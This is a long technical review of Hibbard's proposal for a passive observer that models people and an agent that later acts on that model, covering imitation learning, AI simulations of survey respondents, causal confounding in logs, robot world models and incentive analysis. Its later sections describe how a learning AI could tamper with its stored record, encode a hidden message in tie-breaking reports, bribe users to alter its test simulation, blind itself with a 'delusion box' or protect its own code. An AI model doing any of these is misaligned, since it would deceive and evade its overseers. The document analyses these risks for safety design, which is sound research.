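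Suppose the imitator considers two models plausible. One gives a 70% chance that the demonstrator turns left and a 30% chance that she turns right, and the other gives 50% to each. The imitator then turns left with probability 50%, turns right with probability 30%, and lets the demonstrator choose with the remaining 20%.

In a toy simulation, the demonstrator picked restaurants for three fussy clients of a travel agency, and the imitator began with about half a million models of her. Over 32,768 time steps, about 12,000 of which called for a recommendation, the imitator asked for help about 487 times on average. No client quit in any of the 20 runs.

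Let w be the probability that the imitator gives the true model at the start, and |A| the number of possible actions. Cohen and colleagues prove that

E[Σ (probability of asking)³] ≤ |A| α⁻³ (24/w + 12)

so requests for help become rarer over time. They also show that, with probability at least 1 − α/w, the imitator never stops taking the true model seriously. If α is a hundredth of w, this probability is 99%. As long as it holds, the imitator's choices converge on the demonstrator's. The divergence between the two courses of events also grows no faster than t^(2/3), where t is the number of steps, so the average divergence per step shrinks to zero.

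The last theorem, on disasters, shows that if an event would be sufficiently unlikely with the demonstrator in charge, its probability is also limited when the imitator acts. This theorem and the result on divergence both assume that the world reacts to an action the same way whoever chose it. A client who resented taking advice from a machine would violate this assumption.

The limit on the probability of a disaster is extremely loose. With the travel agency's numbers, where α is 10⁻¹⁴, it falls below 100% only for events that the demonstrator gives a probability below 10 to the power of −10¹⁹. The simulation went far better than the theorem requires, so the theorem explains little of its success. Cohen and colleagues also point out that α must be set without knowing w, and that in many realistic settings no model in the set will match the demonstrator exactly.

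Both designs rely on people during the learning phase, so no surrogate has to be aligned first, and people's mistakes are at least familiar. Both learners influence when a human steps in and eventually take over most of the acting. Hibbard's observer does neither, but its designers could similarly pay people to act while it watches. However, a few mentors can't hold conversations with a whole society, and their records would show how people respond to other people, which may differ from how they respond to an AI.

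### An AI that interviewed a thousand people

The closest modern experiment used an AI interviewer as something like a surrogate. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had it question 1,052 American adults one at a time, by voice, for about two hours each. The interviewer followed an existing sociological script that ran from life stories to views on current issues, and it generated follow-up questions as it went. The paper first appeared as *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, and the figures here come from a November 2026 revision that used a newer model.

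The participants then answered the General Social Survey, a widely used survey of American attitudes, and took a personality test. They also played five economic games for real money and took part in five experiments. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview. For each participant, the researchers gave Claude Opus 5.5 some information about that person and told it to answer in the same way. They left out survey questions that closely resembled interview questions.

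| Basis for the prediction | Survey answers predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| The most common answer to each question | 59.3% |
| Demographic details | 60.4% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| The person's answers to other survey questions | 69.3% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

The interview closed almost half of the gap between guesses based on demographics and people's own consistency. Most of this gain remained after a random 80% of the two-hour transcript was removed, with accuracy falling only to 67.1%. This suggests that an observer could learn a lot from much less data than Hibbard wanted to collect.

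The interviews did not improve predictions of how people played the economic games. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.28 with the interview and 0.27 with demographic details alone. Predicting that everyone would make the average choice also gave an error of 0.28, while people's own second attempts differed from their first by 0.21. The simulated players stayed too close to the choices that would earn the most money. The interviews thus gave the model more information about people's opinions than about what they do when money is at stake. This result supports Hibbard, who wanted to learn values from behaviour because people describe them badly. Park and colleagues suggest adding observed behaviour, such as a record of someone's everyday computer use, collected with consent. That would bring the experiment closer to Hibbard's design, including its surveillance.

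Unlike a surrogate, the interviewer only asked questions. It gave no advice and made no offers, so its transcripts contain few actions whose effects an observer could learn. The simulations also relied on what Claude already knew about society, whereas Hibbard's learning rule starts from the record.

The participants had much better terms than Hibbard's public would. They volunteered, knew the interviewer was an AI, and received $60. Stanford University holds the data for academic research only and has not released the interviews. Three of the authors have since co-founded Simile, a company that simulates human behaviour, so they have a commercial interest in the method.

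### How closely do simulated people match real ones?

Peng and colleagues got less encouraging results when they tested their digital twins on new material. They had the people the twins were modelled on take part in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share a particular article, and compared each person's answers with their twin's. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the twins scored 0.748, which was not significantly different from the 0.746 achieved with demographic details alone. Random answers scored 0.629. The average correlation between twins and people was only 0.20, though this was better than the 0.145 from demographics.

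The results probably differ partly because the questions did. In the experiment by Park and colleagues, the interviews directly stated the answer to about 10% of the survey questions and gave some basis for inferring the answer to about another 40%. Many of the 19 new studies put people in situations less similar to those they had already been asked about. Park and colleagues also repeated one of the tests that the twins had failed. When given only demographic details, a simulated person agreed with a generic simulation 75% of the time and with the real person 61% of the time. When given interview and survey data, it agreed with the generic simulation 64% of the time and with the real person 73% of the time, so it now resembled the person more closely. An acting agent would need to know how people would judge futures that nobody has seen, so the results on unfamiliar questions are more relevant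 to it.

The five experiments are the most direct test of whether a model can predict the effects of actions. In each, the researchers changed something about a situation and measured how people's responses changed. Simulations with interview and survey data exaggerated the effects by a median factor of 4.9, and those with only demographic details by 8.2. The simulations were much better at distinguishing large effects from small ones, with a correlation of 0.92 between simulated and real effect sizes, but five experiments is a small sample. An acting agent that relied on such a model might choose sensibly between two messages but badly overestimate what either would achieve.

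In *HumanStudy-Bench*, Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on 12 classic studies of human behaviour, using four ways of setting up the simulated participants. They ran each study's original statistical analysis on the simulated responses to check whether it led to the same conclusions. Agreement was limited and inconsistent. Changes in the setup had large effects, and larger models were not reliably better. An observer's designers therefore couldn't count on a larger model alone to fix the errors.

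Predicting groups is easier than predicting individuals. The system in *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* uses no interviews or individual training records and can run on a laptop. It got the direction of differences between groups right 84.3% of the time, compared with 76.8% for a statistical model based on demographics. If an acting agent needed only group averages, its designers could drop most of the surveillance. But the agent would then attribute a group's values to members who don't share them, and Hibbard wanted to model each person so that the agent's choices would take everyone's own values into account.

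## What can be learned about actions by watching others act?

An observer that has watched thousands of people use a lift can report that the lift usually arrives soon after someone presses the button. An agent that relies on this report needs to know whether the lift will come if the agent presses the button, which the report doesn't establish. The report could be accurate even if the button is broken, for example if a doorman sends the lift down whenever he sees a resident cross the lobby.

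Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed much of the mathematics of causation, sorts causal knowledge into three levels. Association is how often B follows A in a record, written P(B | A). Intervention is how often B would follow if someone did A regardless of their usual reasons for doing it, written P(B | do(A)). Counterfactuals describe what would have happened in a particular past case if someone had acted differently. Bengio and colleagues want Scientist AI to answer questions about interventions as well as associations.

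Pearl argued that a system learning only from observed data stays at the level of association, however sophisticated its training objective. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, dispute part of this but agree that observations alone don't generally reveal causal structure. Exceptions require special assumptions, such as linear effects with equal amounts of noise in every variable.

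### Comfort that seems to cause distress

Suppose surrogates hold 1,000 conversations, half with upset people and half with calm ones. They can hear the difference, and they comfort 90% of the upset people but only 10% of the calm ones. Some people are distressed later on:

| | Comforted | Distressed later | Not comforted | Distressed later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upset people | 450 | 270 (60%) | 50 | 40 (80%) |
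| Calm people | 50 | 5 (10%) | 450 | 90 (20%) |
| Everyone | 500 | 275 (55%) | 500 | 130 (26%) |

Comfort helps both groups. But if the log contains only the surrogates' actions and the later distress, the observer sees only the bottom row, where distress is about twice as common after comfort because most of the people who received it were already upset. Their mood is a confounder, a hidden cause that influences both an action and its apparent result.

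An acting agent that took the bottom row at face value would stop comforting people and expect 26% of them to be distressed. In fact, 50% would be distressed, the average of 80% and 20%. If the agent comforted everyone, 35% would be, the average of 60% and 10%.

A longer log wouldn't help, because the percentages would stay the same. A different world could produce the same log. In that world, everyone starts out in the same mood, and the surrogates' attempts to comfort people raise distress from 26% to 55%. The two worlds differ only in what would happen if the surrogates changed their behaviour, so nothing in this log can distinguish them.

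Hibbard's learning rule would get this wrong because its programs take actions as inputs and predict only the observations, so none can explain the log by modeling upset people as more likely to be comforted. With enough data, the rule would select a program that predicts a 55% chance of distress after comfort and a 26% chance without it.

### Recording reasons or removing them

One repair is to record what the surrogates heard. The observer can then estimate the effect of comfort separately for upset and calm people, and average the results according to how common each group is:

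P(distress | do(comfort)) = P(upset) × P(distress | upset, comfort) + P(calm) × P(distress | calm, comfort)

This gives 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.35, the correct answer. The misleading 55% comes from weighting the same two distress rates by 0.9 and 0.1, the shares of upset and calm people among those who received comfort. Statisticians call the corrected calculation back-door adjustment.

Hibbard's rule can already make this correction, because a program can use a tone of voice recorded before the action to predict what follows. Surrogates are software, so their designers can log every input that affects their choices. When the observer watches people, their reasons for acting are much harder to record. A nurse may check one patient more often because of a hunch that the patient is getting worse. No camera could detect that hunch, so the observer might conclude that frequent checks make patients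 worse.

The other fix is to have the surrogates decide by tossing a coin. They would then comfort 250 upset and 250 calm people, of whom 150 + 25 = 175 would be distressed later, or 35%. Among the 500 people they didn't comfort, 200 + 50 = 250 would be distressed, or 50%. Both percentages are right, and the observer can get them without knowing that mood matters, or even that a confounder exists.

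But randomizing would mean that the surrogates leave 250 upset people without comfort instead of 50, and the total number of distressed people would rise from 405 to 425. Designers could reduce the harm by randomizing only a small share of conversations, though learning would then be slower. For more dangerous actions, randomizing even a small share might do too much harm.

Randomizing also leaves counterfactual questions open. Distress rates of 35% with comfort and 50% without it could mean that comfort spares 15% of people from distress and harms nobody, or that it spares 50% and causes distress in another 35%. The observer could correctly recommend comfort as a policy without knowing whether it had helped any particular person.

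### When a model treats its own choice as evidence

A related error can occur when a model trained on other people's actions begins to act. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) explains it with a game in which one box contains a prize and another contains a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model trained on records of the expert correctly learns that whichever box the expert opens contains the prize.

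Now suppose the model plays but has no information about where the prize is. It imitates the expert by choosing each box with probability 50%, and happens to choose box 1. If it treats this choice like one of the expert's, it will infer that the prize is in box 1 and predict a certain win, although the true chance is still 50%. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion. To calculate the chance correctly, the model must treat its choice as an intervention, which carries no information about where the prize was, and use the same back-door formula as in the comfort example.

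In another simulation, an expert chose between five slot machines. The best one paid out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert chose the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. A model of this expert then played 20 rounds without knowing which machine was best. When it treated its own choices as evidence, it ended up mostly choosing a wrong machine in two of three runs. In one of those, it chose machine 3 in 19 of the 20 rounds and won only five times. When it treated its choices as interventions, it ended up mostly choosing the best machine in all three runs.

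The probabilities explain why the model kept choosing machine 3 after losing. The expert is six times as likely to choose machine 3 if it is the best machine as if another one is. So each time the model chooses machine 3 and counts this as evidence, the odds that machine 3 is best, compared with any one of the others, go up by a factor of six. A loss should reduce those odds by a factor of three, because the best machine loses 25% of the time and the others 75%. Every losing round therefore doubles the odds in favour of machine 3.

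Hibbard's acting agent would avoid this error because its equations treat actions as inputs, so it never takes its own choice of action as evidence. Ortega and colleagues point out that standard methods in control and reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) avoid it in the same way. Treating actions as inputs is therefore right for an agent's own choices, but it can mislead the agent about surrogates that acted for hidden reasons. A language model is more prone to self-delusion because it predicts its own words and other people's as a single stream of text. But the error is small if the text already makes the hidden facts clear.

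Ortega and colleagues' method can prevent the error if the expert is available during training. The model makes its own choice, the expert then reveals what they would have done, and training adjusts the model towards the expert's answer. This doesn't work with a finished log. Suppose a surrogate comforted someone but the model in training chooses not to. The log doesn't show how that conversation would have continued. Substituting a conversation in which the surrogate offered no comfort doesn't solve the problem, because the person in it was usually calm rather than upset.

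Ortega and colleagues described learning to act from such logs as an open problem, and stressed that the problem doesn't result from a shortage of data. The learner needs assumptions about the possible hidden causes. Hibbard's two-stage design has this problem because the surrogates finish their work before the acting agent starts.

### Actions that nobody took

A log can also lack coverage, as when nobody in Hibbard's small world did b. The gap may affect only some situations. Suppose the surrogates comfort every upset person. Even if the observer knows everyone's mood, it has no data on upset people who receive no comfort. If the surrogates comforted nobody, the distress rate could be anywhere from 10% to 60%, depending on what happens to the upset half. Careful surrogates make coverage worse by avoiding harmful actions, as a prudent human mentor would.

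Robotics researchers have the same difficulty with environment models, which they call world models. Gao, Liang and colleagues (2026) write in *DreamDojo* that most robot datasets consist of expert demonstrations, and that models trained on them often fail to respond properly to actions the experts didn't take. A model that has seen only successful grasps might show a cup rising with the gripper even when the gripper has missed it.

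Gao and colleagues filmed a humanoid robot doing things absent from existing robot data, such as patting a toy or reaching for an object and missing. They compared the real video with the network's predictions, using a standard measure of similarity in decibels (higher is better). Training on varied human video before the robot data raised the score only from 20.5 to 20.9. In a separate comparison, changing how the network received the robot's actions and how training scored changes between frames raised it from 19.4 to 21.0. Better use of the recorded actions therefore seems to have mattered at least as much as additional video.

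Gaps in coverage may also explain an odd result in *RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2026). Zholus and colleagues tested π0.5, a model that follows written instructions, on a robot arm. It succeeded in 53% of attempts to pick up an object and place it somewhere else, but never managed the apparently simpler task of lifting one. They suggest that the word "lift" was too rare in the model's robot data, but didn't test this explanation. If it is right, a record can contain many examples of a skill but few of the instruction for it.

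The usual precaution is to make the acting agent pessimistic, so that it gives low ratings to actions it has little data on. Yang (2026), in *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World*, lists this need for pessimism as a limitation of learning from a fixed dataset. Pessimism keeps the agent close to what the surrogates did, which is probably safer, but the agent will also miss good actions that nobody tried. Yang would instead have agents practise mostly inside a world model and occasionally in the real world, using the results to correct the model. The agent would then keep learning after it starts to act, whereas Hibbard wanted it to finish learning first.

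### Learning how to experiment

A record can contain experiments as well as ordinary behaviour. Lampinen and colleagues use this to argue that passive learning can achieve more than Pearl's remarks suggest. They consider a system of n variables, some of which influence others. The record shows an expert dealing with many such systems. In each one, the expert sets every variable in turn, watches what changes, and then uses the results to reach a goal.

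A learner can copy the experiments easily because they always follow the same routine. It can then use the routine on a new system to find the causal links, even ones that were absent from every system in the record. In principle, it could use those links to reach its goal. This formal argument shows only that such learning is possible, so Lampinen and colleagues also tested whether neural networks can do it.

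The first test used five variables, A to E, with a new set of causal links in each episode. The network could experiment for five moves, and then had to make a particular variable as large as possible. During training, it only imitated the expert's recorded choices. The researchers excluded from training every system in which D influenced E, even indirectly, which left 1,277 possible causal structures. They then tested the network on systems where the strongest influence on E came from D or passed through it.

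The network earned close to the maximum reward on these new systems. Its choices also matched the expert's more closely than the choices of four simpler rules did, such as repeating the experiment with the highest value or relying on correlations. The variety of the record mattered a great deal. With 428 training structures the network did less well on new links, and with 195 it did poorly. In a version with ten variables, where a cue marked the five relevant ones, the network experimented correctly on combinations absent from the record.

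Explanations in words helped with a harder problem in one dataset, where the rewarded object always differed from the others in colour, shape and texture at once, so the rewards didn't reveal which feature mattered. Some networks also learned to predict explanations that mentioned shape, and others learned to predict explanations that mentioned texture. When the researchers later separated the three features, each network chose the object that was odd in the feature its explanations had mentioned. False explanations could have taught the networks the wrong feature just as easily, so a learner of this kind depends on the explanations being true.

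Lampinen and colleagues also tested Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model trained only to predict text. They gave it four examples of a similar game played in words. In these examples, only two of the three features ever determined the reward. Chinchilla could work out from its own experiments when the third feature determined the reward, but only if the examples included explanations or step-by-step reasoning.

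These results are encouraging for an observer whose record includes experiments. The expert set each variable by routine, without any hidden reason connected to the outcome, so the record contained real interventions. Lampinen and colleagues point out that the experimental data in a scientific paper are still interventional for someone who only reads the paper. An observer could learn in the same way from published trials, or from surrogates that sometimes chose at random.

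However, the networks could carry out their own experiments during the test. When the researchers removed the experimentation phase, or let the networks only watch the new system, performance fell sharply. An observer faced with an unfamiliar system would be in much the same position, since it might know which experiment to run but would need someone else to run it. The test systems were also very small compared with a society and had no feedback loops.

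### How much action data do video models need?

Video offers far more material than any collection of experiments, but most of it has no record of the exact actions people took. In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) tested how much such video could help a robot. They first trained a network to predict hidden parts of clips from more than a million hours of internet video. At this stage, its predictions did not take into account the actions an agent might choose.

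The researchers then trained a second network on under 62 hours of video of a robot arm. The data included the arm's position in every frame, and they calculated each action from the change in position. They call the video "unlabeled" because it had no labels for tasks, rewards or success. The model predicts the effects of possible movements, and a planning program picks the movements whose predicted result looks most like a picture of the goal.

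Assran and colleagues tested the system on robot arms in two laboratories that didn't appear in the training data. Guided by pictures of the intermediate steps, it picked up and moved a cup in 80% of trials and a box in 65%. Octo, a model trained to imitate robot demonstrations, succeeded in 15% of trials with the cup and 10% with the box. The researchers ran only 20 trials for each object, and they had to try several camera positions before finding one that worked well.

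Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) made a more direct measurement in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, using Dreamer 4, a system that learns to play the video game Minecraft. They trained its world model on 2,541 hours of video of people playing, but withheld most of the recorded mouse and keyboard actions. They then scored how closely its predictions matched real video, with 0% set by a model trained with no actions and 100% by one trained with all of them. With 10 hours of actions, the model scored 53% on one measure of image quality and 75% on another. With 100 hours, it scored 85% and 100%.

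The model's knowledge of actions also carried over to worlds it had seen only in unlabelled video. When Hafner and colleagues provided actions only for the game's ordinary world, the model still achieved 76% and 80% on the same two measures in the game's two other worlds.

Dreamer 4 also learned to collect diamonds, which takes an experienced player about 20 minutes, without playing the real game during training. It practised inside its world model and then found diamonds in 0.7% of hour-long test games. Its predecessor, described in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), learned to find them by playing the real game for up to 100 million steps. But the Dreamer 4 agent that found diamonds had trained with action labels for all 2,541 hours of video. The experiment with 100 hours of labels tested only the quality of the predictions, so it doesn't show that 100 hours are enough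 to learn to act well.

| System | Video without recorded actions | Data with recorded actions |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2 robot planner | Over 1 million hours | Under 62 hours |
| Dreamer 4, prediction test | About 2,440 hours | 100 hours |
| Dreamer 4, diamond agent | None | 2,541 hours |
| RoboJEPA | Video used to train its encoder | 6,692 hours |

Half of the data that Hafner and colleagues used to train their agent came from stretches of play in which someone completed a relevant task. They kept the world model from learning its predictions from that half, because the predictions would have become too optimistic. A model that sees only successful attempts will tend to predict success whatever the player does.

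The successors from 2026 still need recorded actions. RoboJEPA, from the same company as V-JEPA 2, uses an improved version of V-JEPA 2's video network and more than 100 times as much action data. Its largest model grasped objects in 67% of trials, lifted them in 50%, and picked them up and placed them elsewhere in 27%. The last figure is lower than V-JEPA 2's, but RoboJEPA received only a picture of the final goal and no intermediate steps. In simulation, pushing an object towards a target required about 10²² arithmetic operations of training, roughly 100 times as many as simple arm movements did.

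DreamDojo addresses the shortage of action labels by inferring actions from the video. One network compresses the change between two consecutive frames into 32 numbers, which then stand in for the action. Gao and colleagues compared this with training on the same human videos without any actions, and with the ideal case in which special equipment had recorded the hand movements. They then trained all versions on robot data with real actions. On one test, the inferred actions provided 88% of the benefit of the recorded ones, while video alone provided 58%. On another, the inferred actions provided 75% and video alone provided no benefit.

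One weakness of inferring actions from video is that a change between two frames may be something that nobody did. Gao and colleagues found that in video filmed from a person's own viewpoint, the inferred actions mostly captured that person's movements, but this might not hold for a camera watching a crowded street. The final stage also requires real robot actions, as it does in *GeoLAM* (2026) and *Native Action-Prior Learning from Videos for World Action Models* (2026), which both start with video that has no action labels and then train on labelled robot demonstrations.

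Surrogates can log every word they send, so Hibbard's observer would have plenty of labels for those actions. But it would depend on cameras and on inferences like DreamDojo's to label what people do with their hands. The video models also have an easier task than the observer would. They predict seconds of physical movement, which anyone can check against what happens next, while the effects of advice on someone's life may take years to appear.

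## Does the observer gain anything by doing more than reporting?

An observer with gaps in its record could fill many of them by acting. For example, it could press the lift button itself, or get the surrogates to withhold comfort for a day and watch what happened. Hibbard argues that it would have no reason to. According to his proposition (Proposition 2 in *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors*, Proposition 7.1 in the book), the observer will report its model accurately and will take no unintended instrumental actions. An accurate report here is one that gives the program the learning rule selected, even if that program is wrong about the world.

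### The proof, line by line

Hibbard admits that the result "may seem obvious", but he thinks it worth proving because unintended behaviours are so subtle. With h₀ as the recorded history and φ(q) as the prior probability of program q, the argument runs as follows:

1. The observer consists only of the learning rule. It lacks the equations for utility, forecasts and choice of action.
2. Hibbard nevertheless treats it as an agent, with the score P(h₀ | q) φ(q) as its implicit utility function and the report as its implicit action.
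3. The score depends only on h₀ and q.
4. The history ends before the observer computes and reports its answer, so the report can't change h₀.
5. A false report therefore can't raise the score.
6. The observer makes no predictions, so it won't predict the effects of its report.

Hibbard's first line is almost enough on its own, since a procedure without a utility function has no goal for instrumental actions to serve. Treating the procedure as an agent gives a sceptic more to attack. Even then, its implicit utility function is unusual because it scores a program only once, against a finished record, whereas the coffee robot added up its utility function's scores of future histories step by step. The observer therefore has no later score that staying switched on could protect.

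The argument depends mostly on the third and fourth lines, and later work provides a general test for this kind of reasoning. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) draw a decision problem as a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, where one point is the decision and another is the utility. An agent has an "instrumental control incentive" over something if the agent can influence its utility through that thing. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020), a preprint that contributed to the paper, proved that a diagram allows a control incentive exactly when a path of arrows runs from the decision, through the thing in question, to the utility.

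One of their examples is a system that recommends posts to get as many clicks as possible. The posts affect the user's opinions, which affect the clicks, so the system may gain by manipulating those opinions. The observer's report also affects what people think and do, but no arrow leads from those effects to its score, because the record was complete before anyone read the report. The test therefore rules out an incentive to influence people, but an accurate report could still do so, for example by starting a bank run, even though nothing in the score favours reports that do.

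### Indifference and accuracy

Hibbard drew a stronger conclusion from the fifth line in his 2012 paper than in his later book. In the paper, he wrote that computing and reporting the most accurate model is the "only way" for the observer to maximize its score. In the book, he claimed only that the observer can't increase its score by reporting an inaccurate model. The difference depends on whether the score applies to the program the observer finds or the one it reports.

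In the earlier example with three observations, suppose that the lookup table is two bits longer than the 80% program. If the 80% program's prior counts as 1, its score is 0.128 and the lookup table's is 0.0625. If the score applies to whichever program the observer reports, reporting the lookup table roughly halves the score, and the honest report is the single best choice. But the learning rule uses the score to search for a program. Once the search has found the 80% program, the score stays at 0.128 whatever the observer then prints, so under this reading the observer neither gains nor loses by misreporting.

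The book's claim holds under both readings, and the 2012 claim only under the first. Indifference can't explain why the report would be accurate, since an agent that is indifferent between two reports might give either. The report would be accurate because Hibbard defined the observer as a procedure that finds the highest-scoring program and outputs it. Similarly, a calculator shows 12 for 3 × 4 because its designers connected the display to the result, although a wrong answer would have no consequences for the calculator. The first half of the proposition is thus close to a restatement of the design, and whoever builds an observer has to make sure that it outputs the program it finds.

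Hibbard's equation also doesn't determine which program the observer reports when two programs of the same length fit the record equally well. This can happen, for example, if they contain the same instructions in a different order. Twenty independent two-way ties would allow about a million equally good reports, enough to encode a hidden 20-bit message. Nothing in the design would produce such a message, but designers could prevent one with a fixed rule, such as choosing the program that comes first alphabetically.

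Indifference is still useful because, if the score rewarded some false reports, any process that searched for higher scores would tend to find them, and a more capable search would find them more often. Without such a reward, a false report could come only from a fault, and there is no particular reason for a fault to produce a falsehood that helps the machine.

### Does the observer make predictions?

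The proof's last line is true of the observer's algorithm but not of the model it learns. People may well discuss the project while the observer is recording, and Hibbard accepts that the history may contain enough information to predict how they will use the report. A good environment model would include that prediction. If someone ran the model forward, it might simulate engineers reading the report and building an agent that acts.

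Even the algorithm makes predictions in a narrower sense. Each factor in a product such as 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 is a forecast of the next observation, but that observation is already in the record. The observer never runs a program past the end of the record or uses a model to compare what would follow from different reports.

Bengio and colleagues want Scientist AI to be able to forecast anything, including the effects of its own answers, and they think it can do so safely. They distinguish making such a forecast, which is a claim about the world, from choosing an answer because of its effects. Their design relies on a fixed dataset rather than a limit on forecasts. The AI is trained to explain that dataset as a scientific theory explains the world, without changing it. If they are right, Hibbard's last line is an extra precaution, because forecasts of the report's effects would be harmless as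 long as nothing used them to choose the report.

Hibbard considers a harder case, in which a machine does use forecasts to choose. He worries that an agent being tested in the simulated world of *Decision Support for Safe AI Design* might discover its situation and try to bribe its users by offering to work for them in the real world if they changed the simulation in its favour. His main safeguard is again the order of events. Nobody looks at the results until the simulation ends, and the agent's utility is zero after that, so the offer arrives too late to raise its utility. He doesn't claim that this completely resolves the problem. Because the simulated agent chooses actions for their consequences, its safety depends on people waiting until the simulation ends to look at the results. The observer would not plan a bribe even if someone read its report early.

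### What the proof assumes

The proof needs a fixed history, exact maximization, a single report and no other channel to the world.

In the equations, h₀ is what happened, but a real observer would work from a stored copy, which something could alter. Suppose a process aimed for the highest score and could choose the stored record as well as the program. It could replace (a, 1, a, 0, b, 1) with (a, 1, a, 1, b, 1). A program that always produces 1 would then fit perfectly, and if it were as short as the 80% program, the score would rise from 0.128 to 1. The model would be worthless as a description of the world. Hibbard's rule can't change the record because it chooses only among programs, but the score itself gives no protection against tampering.

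An observer that maximizes exactly always reports the best program, so extra computing power could not improve the result. But a real observer could only approximate the search, and would report the best program it had found so far. Suppose a limited search has found the lookup table but not yet the 80% program. More time or more processors could then raise the score from 0.0625 to 0.128. If anything selected the machine's actions to raise its score, acquiring hardware would be useful, as it was for the chess robot.

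A practical observer would probably be a neural network, and *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) points out that a model trained entirely on historical data might still learn something that generalizes to influencing outcomes once people deploy it with information that it can influence them.

If the observer makes a second report, the record for that report includes people's reactions to the first. In the diagrams of Everitt and colleagues, this adds the missing path from a report, through people, to a later score. Whether this path creates a problem depends largely on whether the observer is designed to choose each report separately or to take the second into account when choosing the first.

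The claim that the observer takes no other actions depends partly on Hibbard giving it only one output. The equations also leave out the physical effects of a running computer, such as heat and radio noise. If engineers also let the observer aim a camera, they would need a rule for where to aim it, because the learning rule ranks programs, not camera angles. The new rule would create its own incentives, which the proof doesn't cover. Two obvious choices would be to aim the camera where it most improves the observer's predictions or where it adds most to the observer's knowledge, but these can lead to opposite behaviour.

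### Learners that can choose what they see

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau compared the two aims by giving theoretical agents modelled on AIXI a "delusion box", which sits between the world and the agent's senses. Each of the agent's actions has two parts, one that affects the world and one that programs the box to change what the agent observes. For example, a robot could build a simple delusion box by hanging a photograph in front of its own camera.

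The prediction-seeking agent scores 1 when it correctly predicts its next observation and 0 otherwise, and it chooses actions to maximize its total score over a set period. Ring and Orseau argue that it will program the delusion box to show it something predictable, such as an endless row of zeros. Each wrong prediction eliminates at least half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by probability, so learning that the world belongs to a group with prior probability p takes about log₂(1/p) mistakes. Suppose the true world has a prior probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, and all worlds that contain a delusion box have a combined prior of 2⁻²⁰. The agent would need about 1,000 mistakes to learn exactly which world it is in, but only about 20 to become convinced that there is a box. It can then avoid almost all the remaining mistakes by using the box to make its observations predictable.

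The knowledge-seeking agent tries to rule out as many candidate worlds as it can. Its utility is −ρ(h), measured at one point in the future, where ρ(h) is the probability it originally gave to the history h. Surprising histories therefore score best. The box offers this agent little, because the output of a program it wrote itself reveals nothing about the world outside the box. Orseau explained the point in an interview, MIRI's *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013): knowledge can't be faked, because the agent "already knows what it would introduce". (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is the later name of the Singularity Institute.)

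These results are less firmly established than Hibbard's proposition. Ring and Orseau present them as "statements" with "arguments" rather than as theorems, and Hibbard says the arguments are not complete proofs. The statement about knowledge-seeking applies to an idealized agent that already knows how the true world works. Ring and Orseau expect a learning agent to act similarly, but don't prove it. They also claim only that the agent won't use the box consistently, so it may still use it occasionally.

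The original knowledge-seeking agent had another weakness, which Orseau described in the interview. It was designed for worlds without randomness, and in a world with randomness it could mistake noise for information and watch an untuned television forever. Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, corrected this by measuring knowledge differently. Their agent values observations that change its beliefs about which world it is in, whereas the original values observations that are hard to predict. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) calls the new kind of agent information-seeking and the old kind entropy-seeking.

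Tossing a coin shows the difference between entropy and information gain. If the agent knows that the coin is fair, every toss provides one bit of entropy but no information gain, because the result doesn't change the agent's beliefs about the coin. An entropy-seeking agent could keep tossing it forever. If the coin is equally likely to have two heads or two tails, the first toss provides one bit of both entropy and information gain, and later tosses provide neither.

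Hibbard's observer is more like the prediction-seeking agent than like either kind of knowledge-seeker, because its score also rises when the observations are easy to predict, as the altered record of three 1s showed. The prediction-seeking agent deceives itself because it can choose its future observations, whereas the observer is protected because its observations are all in the past. If the observer were given control of a camera and still rewarded for good predictions, it would lose that protection and might point the camera at a blank wall to make its observations easy to predict.

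### Curiosity with the power to act

Rewarding knowledge instead would stop the agent from pointing its camera at a wall, but an agent that doesn't deceive itself can still be dangerous. In the second part of their paper, Ring and Orseau place each agent's code inside the world, where something might rewrite it. The prediction-seeking agent can make unlimited correct predictions by using the box to control what it observes, but only while its code stays intact, so it has a reason to protect itself. This creates a dilemma, because watching for threats means looking at the real world and making mistakes. The knowledge-seeking agent also has to protect its code so that it can keep choosing informative actions. But it doesn't come to care only about survival, because surviving doesn't by itself bring new knowledge.

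Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for general AI, but Hibbard's book warns that such agents are susceptible to unintended instrumental actions. This criticism applies to one version of his own 2011 learner, because the book suggests, in a simple example, that the learner could use the knowledge-seeking function as its training utility function. In a world with people in it, such a learner would have reasons to acquire telescopes, laboratories and more time to use them. The observer has no such reasons, because its designers decide when the record ends and what goes into it.

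An information-seeking agent learns more than a passive observer because it can try actions itself, but this also makes it more dangerous. Hibbard's observer depends on someone else to try them. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* notes that an information-seeking agent also learns to predict the results of actions it didn't take.

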